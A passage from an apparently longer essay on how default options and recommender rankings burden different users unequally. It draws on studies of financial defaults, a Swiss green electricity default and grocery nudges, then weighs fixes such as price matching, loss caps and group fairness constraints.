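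Some people benefit from the priority. Kalisvaart and colleagues note that their study of greener recipes did not consider price or people who actively want greener products. For those people, a greener list may also be more accurate. When λ is the same for everyone, they get what they wanted, while someone on a restricted diet wastes time.

### Defaults move people with less knowledge more

How much a default burdens users also depends on who keeps it. Someone who notices an unsuitable default and changes it loses a few seconds, while someone who keeps it may be worse off for years.

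In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) tested whether defaults affect some people more than others. In their first experiment, 825 people answered five questions about money, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. Each question had a best answer, the one that would save the most money. For each person and question, the researchers randomly preselected the best answer, a worse one or none.

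People chose the best answer 78 percent of the time when it was the default, 71 percent when there was no default and 62 percent when the default was a worse answer. The default's effect was more than twice as large in the bottom half of the sample by socioeconomic status, which combined income, education and occupation. A good default therefore narrowed the gap between participants of higher and lower status, and a bad one widened it.

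Differences in knowledge seem to explain most of this. Once the researchers accounted for participants' financial literacy and skill with numbers, status no longer made a significant difference. They suggest that people who find a decision confusing feel less certain and more anxious, and so rely more on the option already selected. Participants expected the default to make almost no difference, predicting on average that they would be right 65 percent of the time with a good default and 64 percent with a bad one.

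Participants with lower status also kept the default more often when the researchers asked people to choose flight insurance, a laptop and a painkiller. These choices had no correct answer, so the earlier result probably didn't arise only because less knowledgeable people had no other way to find the right one. Lower-status employees also kept the default more often in a survey of real pension plans, in which 753 people said that their employer had enrolled them automatically.

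In a later experiment with 287 people, including 75 business students, status made no difference, though financial literacy still did. The evidence applies better to preselected options than to rankings. When the researchers sorted ten options from best to worst, people chose the best one 46 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when the order was random, which was not a significant difference. Sorting the supermarket lists in the British trial had a much clearer effect, perhaps because those shoppers were looking for something acceptable rather than working out a correct answer.

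Mrkva and colleagues also did not test the harder case of a default that costs the user money for someone else's benefit, such as a more expensive green tariff. One of their experiments included light bulbs and window insulation, but the correct choice was always the cheapest.

### What the Swiss default cost poorer households

The survey by Ghesla and colleagues covers that case. They asked customers of a Swiss utility which of five electricity contracts they would choose if none were preselected. The table shows the answers, in rounded figures, of the 892 households that held the default contract.

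| Monthly household income (Swiss francs) | Would choose a cheaper contract | Would choose the default | Would choose a greener contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,000 | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Over 10,000 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

Half the households in the lowest income group were paying for greener electricity than they said they wanted, and only a quarter would have chosen the contract they had.

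Ghesla and colleagues conclude that a green default can act as a "hidden tax on the poor". This is partly right. Poorer households were more likely to overpay, and the same bill takes a larger share of a small income. But a third of the richest group were overpaying too. In an analysis of all the factors together, income did not independently predict who would have preferred a cheaper contract, but having less education and not owning a home did.

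The amounts were small. The default cost one Swiss cent more per kilowatt-hour than the cheapest contract. The researchers estimate that households across the city that preferred cheaper contracts paid about $400,000 a year more in total than they would have with those contracts, or roughly $30 each. Some of them might consider that a fair price for not having to think about electricity, a benefit the researchers acknowledge they could not measure.

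The stronger objection is that most of the extra money did almost nothing for the climate. The researchers estimate that the default avoided about 4,000 tonnes of emissions a year, at roughly $100 a tonne. Their figures are very different when broken down by the contract people preferred.

| Contract the household would have chosen | Extra paid per year | Emissions avoided per year | Cost per tonne |
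|---|---|---|---|
| One step cheaper than the default | $337,000 | 155 tonnes | about $2,200 |
| The cheapest | $61,000 | 3,892 tonnes | about $16 |

Households that wanted the contract one step cheaper than the default paid about 85 percent of the extra cost, but that contract produced nearly as little carbon dioxide. Even if a tonne of emissions does $200 of harm, their burden was about eleven times the benefit. Nearly all the emissions savings came from households that wanted the cheapest contract, and those savings are uncertain. The researchers did not know where that contract's unlabelled power came from and based its emissions on coal, although much of Switzerland's electricity is nuclear. They describe the estimate as at the higher end.

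The survey could overstate or understate the burden. Choosing a cheaper contract in a survey takes no effort, so some respondents who did so might not have bothered to switch in practice. But only 16 percent of households replied, and people who had actively chosen a contract were more likely to reply. Inattentive customers, who are the most likely to hold a contract that doesn't suit them, are therefore underrepresented.

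### Evidence from grocery shops

If defaults affect poorer people more, healthy-food nudges in shops might also help them more. Stuber, Beulens and colleagues (2024), in *Can nudge interventions targeting healthy food purchases...*, tested this by combining data on individual shoppers from four controlled trials in the United States, England and the Netherlands. The shops put fruit beside the checkout, enlarged their vegetable displays, added labels or placed a message in the trolley about what other customers bought.

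The main analysis followed 638 people, for whom fruit and vegetables typically made up a quarter of purchases. The nudges had no overall effect on that share, and this did not differ by education level. An analysis of 855 people at a single point in time had the same results.

This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. If a nudge changes almost nobody's shopping, a trial can't clearly show which groups it affects most. As Stuber and colleagues point out, an average effect of zero could also hide opposite effects in different groups, and the trials were too small to rule out modest differences. All four took place among disadvantaged populations, so they compared more and less educated people in similar circumstances, not poor districts with rich ones. The trials also defined education differently, and one counted anyone who had finished high school as highly educated.

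The shops did not always carry out the plan in full. In the largest Dutch trial, staff made 72 percent of the planned changes. The two trials that reported full implementation found positive effects on their own measures. This problem would be smaller for an online shop, which could apply a ranking to every page.

*Equity Effects of Dietary Nudging Field Experiments* (Schüz, Meyerhof and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a wider range of studies in cafeterias, restaurants and shops. The 19 studies contained 46 comparisons between more and less advantaged groups.

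| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference between groups | 26 |
| Larger benefit for the less disadvantaged | 14 |
| Larger benefit for the more disadvantaged | 6 |

Of the 46 comparisons, 38 concerned nudges that give people information, such as calorie counts and traffic-light labels. Twelve of these favoured the less disadvantaged. When coffee shops posted calorie counts, for instance, the calories in customers' orders fell more in areas with higher incomes and more graduates. Only four concerned nudges that make healthy food more convenient, and two of those favoured the more disadvantaged. In one, three stores placed small packs of fruit and vegetables beside the checkout, and sales rose more among shoppers who used government food assistance.

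The contrast makes sense, because a label helps only people who have the time and knowledge to use it, while a pack of fruit at the checkout takes little effort to choose. But four comparisons are too few to establish a rule. The other convenience study with results that favoured poorer shoppers tested a two-for-one offer, which is as much a discount as a nudge. Poorer shoppers were less likely to use the offer, though those who did spent more on healthy food.

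The totals also need careful reading because "disadvantaged" covers many things. Eleven of the 46 comparisons were between men and women, and only ten concerned income or education. Counting comparisons also gives small and large studies equal weight, and eight of the studies did not formally test whether the groups differed. Of the 147 articles the researchers examined in full, 129 had not compared groups in this way. Grummon and colleagues found no differences by age or by concern for health or the environment in their trial of food swaps, but that does not settle whether there were differences by income.

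### Why the results differ

These studies tested different kinds of influence, so they disagree less than they appear to. A default takes effect when a person does nothing, so it most affects people who are unsure, busy or unaware that they can choose. People have to read a label and act on it, which favours those with more knowledge. A display that shoppers barely notice has little effect on anyone.

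Whether a stronger effect is good depends on how well the default suits the people it moves. In the experiments by Mrkva and colleagues, everybody had the same goal and one answer was best for all of them, so it was an advantage that defaults moved the least knowledgeable people furthest. The Swiss customers wanted different contracts, so the same tendency to keep a default left many of them with the wrong one. If an employer automatically enrols its staff in a pension plan, the employer can't tell from a high take-up rate whether low-paid workers have gained savings they badly need or lost cash they need even more.

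Differences between groups matter when choosing between a health priority and a carbon priority. A preselected low-salt soup at the same price might help poorer customers most, because they are more likely to keep it and often have more diet-related illness. A preselected organic soup at a higher price would reach the same customers but cost them more. Breaking the results down by group can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a default.

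A review of experiments on when nudges work seems to contradict the Swiss survey. In *Nudgeability*, De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) concluded that nudges can't move people towards something they don't want. If so, a poor household that wanted cheap power would have switched. About a fifth of the utility's customers held a cheaper contract than the default. The rest may not have thought $30 a year was worth a phone call, or may not have known they could save it. Strong preferences seem to protect people from a default if they know how to act on them. De Ridder and colleagues considered it an open question whether disadvantaged people are easier to nudge.

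The best-supported claim is that people who know less about a decision are more likely to keep a preselected option, and that they are often, though not always, poorer. This does not mean that poorer people are generally more suggestible. A provider could check the claim in its own data by comparing how often different customers override a default and what they choose when it asks them directly.

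### Matching the price

The simplest remedy for an unfair cost is to promote only alternatives that cost no more than the original, which requires no information about the customer. If the beef lasagne costs $6 and the vegetable one $7.50, the site would not promote a vegetable dish until it found one for $6 or less.

Limiting alternatives to a similar price does reduce what the built-in priority can achieve. In the British swap trial by Forwood and colleagues, alternatives had to be close to the original in price, weight and type, which limited the possible effect even if shoppers had accepted every swap. A shop could relax the conditions on weight and type but keep the limit on price. It should also compare cost per portion, since a cheaper pack that feeds two people doesn't replace one that feeds four.

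Matching prices protects people's money but not their time, health or religion, so it would not have stopped the site from recommending pork to a Muslim shopper.

### A cap on each user's loss

A provider can also cap how much relevance any one person loses, as described in the earlier section on ranking. The case of Ana and Ben shows why the cap's unit matters.

| Cap on the loss | Ana sees first | Ben sees first |
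|---|---|---|
| 0.25 of scaled relevance | B | B |
| 15% of the best item's value | B | A |
| $2 | B | A |

A cap in dollars or percent exempts Ben, so the whole carbon cut comes from Ana. B's carbon score is 0.7 lower than A's, so exempting Ben halves the total reduction. If Ben is exempt only because he is rich enough to value everything highly, the cap protects the wrong person. Most shops also have no dollar values, only predicted relevance, which is least reliable for people with unusual needs. Every cap in the table would allow the vegetable lasagne for the shopper recovering from surgery, because the system wrongly predicts that it suits her.

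Caps on users' losses work better when a provider can measure those losses directly, as with money added to the price of a shopping basket or minutes added to a journey. But the same delay is worse for some drivers than others.

*Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (Liu and Burke, 2018) describes an early method that adjusts to the individual. To give more suppliers a chance to appear, the algorithm promotes less familiar suppliers more strongly to users with a higher tolerance for variety. A grocery site could pursue a carbon goal the same way. The drawback is that the site would rely mostly on flexible customers to meet the goal and would exempt anyone who behaved stubbornly. The individual weights discussed in the previous section have the same problem.

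### Ranking within a budget

A recommender can take account of what the customer can afford, instead of matching each product's price. *GLEN-Bench* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for testing food recommenders on this task. The dataset combines US health surveys from 2003 to 2020 with food prices. It links each person to medical conditions, eating habits, poverty and food insecurity, and puts each food in a low, medium or high price tier. A recommender can then look for cheap, low-salt food for someone who has high blood pressure and little money.

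The tiers use the price per 100 grams, which repeats a problem with carbon scores. A kilogram of dried lentils makes many more meals than a kilogram of tinned soup, so comparing prices by weight makes the lentils look more expensive than they are.

Income is also an imperfect guide to what people can buy. *Healthy diets are affordable but often displaced by other foods in Indonesia* (2025) compared households' spending on food with the lowest local cost of a healthy diet. In the poorest fifth of the population, 5 percent of households could not afford one. The figure was 20 percent in the region of Papua and as high as 45 percent in some areas there. A recommender that used household income but not local prices would miss many of the people who most needed suggestions for cheaper food.

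Guessing a budget from past purchases can also wrongly narrow what a user is shown. Leonhardt and colleagues describe a job seeker who lacks confidence and clicks only on badly paid jobs, so the site recommends nothing else. A shop could similarly infer from a few cheap baskets that a customer is poor and stop showing her better food that she could afford.

The data can reveal much more than a budget. Huang and colleagues use the same records to test whether models can detect opioid misuse from diet and social circumstances. The models were not very accurate, but a shop that collected such data to keep its suggestions affordable would still hold information that an insurer or employer might want. Asking customers for a maximum price per meal is safer and probably more accurate.

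### Constraints on the gap between groups

Fairness constraints build a limit on inequality into the ranking. Li, Chen and colleagues developed a well-known early version in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021). They divided Amazon users into the most active 5 percent and everyone else, measuring activity by number of purchases, total spending or the highest price paid. Four recommendation models all served the active group much better. The researchers then re-ranked the lists to maximise relevance while keeping the gap in quality between the groups below a set limit. This narrowed the gap and raised average quality, because the badly served group contained 95 percent of users.

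That encouraging result does not carry over directly to a built-in priority. Li and colleagues were correcting a model that gave most of its users poor recommendations, so there was room for improvement. A carbon priority usually makes recommendations somewhat less relevant, and a fairness constraint only changes which users are affected. The way users are grouped also matters. Total spending isn't officially sensitive information, but it reveals a good deal about income, and neither spending nor activity identifies someone with a medical diet.

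A system can also meet a constraint on the gap by making the better-served group's lists worse. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, avoid this by minimising the losses of the groups that lose most. They calculate the share of relevance that each group loses compared with its best possible lists. Suppose five groups lose 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30 percent. The average loss is only 10 percent, but the two worst-hit groups lose 20 percent on average, and the system tries to reduce that figure instead. A setting called α controls how many groups count, from all of them at α = 0 to only the worst-hit group as α approaches 1.

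In simulations, this method narrowed the gaps between groups while keeping overall relevance competitive. The researchers also found that adding a guarantee of fair exposure for sellers barely reduced relevance for users when each received a single recommendation, but the strictest guarantee lowered it by 15 to 25 percent when each received ten. A shop that wants to cut carbon, protect small suppliers and spare its worst-hit customers may not be able to do all three well.

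The simulations assume that the relevance scores are right and that people pay equal attention to every place on a list. They also protect only groups that someone has defined. If people on restricted diets are scattered across the five groups, each group's average may look fine even though those people get unusable lists.

### Different defaults for different groups

If one default doesn't suit everyone, a provider could give each group its own. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that user fairness can mean treating groups differently. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) applies the idea to low-carbon technology, which households with higher incomes and more education are much more likely to adopt. Spending the same amount on persuading every group would leave that gap in place, while closing it would mean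 spending more on some groups. The paper uses a simulation based on a European survey of travel habits to look for policies that balance equal spending with closing the gap, within a fixed budget.

The Swiss survey allows an estimate of how much tailored defaults would have helped there. Of the 892 households on the default, 275 would have chosen it. If the utility had known every household's income and given each of the three income groups its most popular contract, it would have matched the stated choice of 339 households, or 38 percent. Without using income data, it could have matched 329 by making the next cheaper contract the default for everyone.

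Collecting sensitive data on the whole city would have satisfied ten more households in this sample. Income was too weak a predictor of what people wanted to be much use, and a quarter of the poorest group wanted greener power than the default. A utility that moved those households to a cheaper contract because of their income would have been wrong and condescending.

The cheaper default, however, would put households that want greener power two steps from their choice instead of one. On the study's figures, it would also add roughly 400 tonnes of emissions a year, about a tenth of the reduction the researchers attribute to the existing default. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the city weighs emissions against bills, but it is a better-defined choice than whether to have a green default at all.

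Group defaults are easier to justify when the group's need is clear and a mistake could cause serious harm. A recipe site should not show peanut dishes to people with a peanut allergy, however low the dishes' carbon footprint. Even then, the site needs to know only what the person can't eat, not the medical or religious reason. A short list of such limits that the customer can fill in and change would have helped the shopper with the low-fibre diet and the one who avoids pork. The site can apply these limits as filters before it calculates any scores, so that no value of λ can override them.
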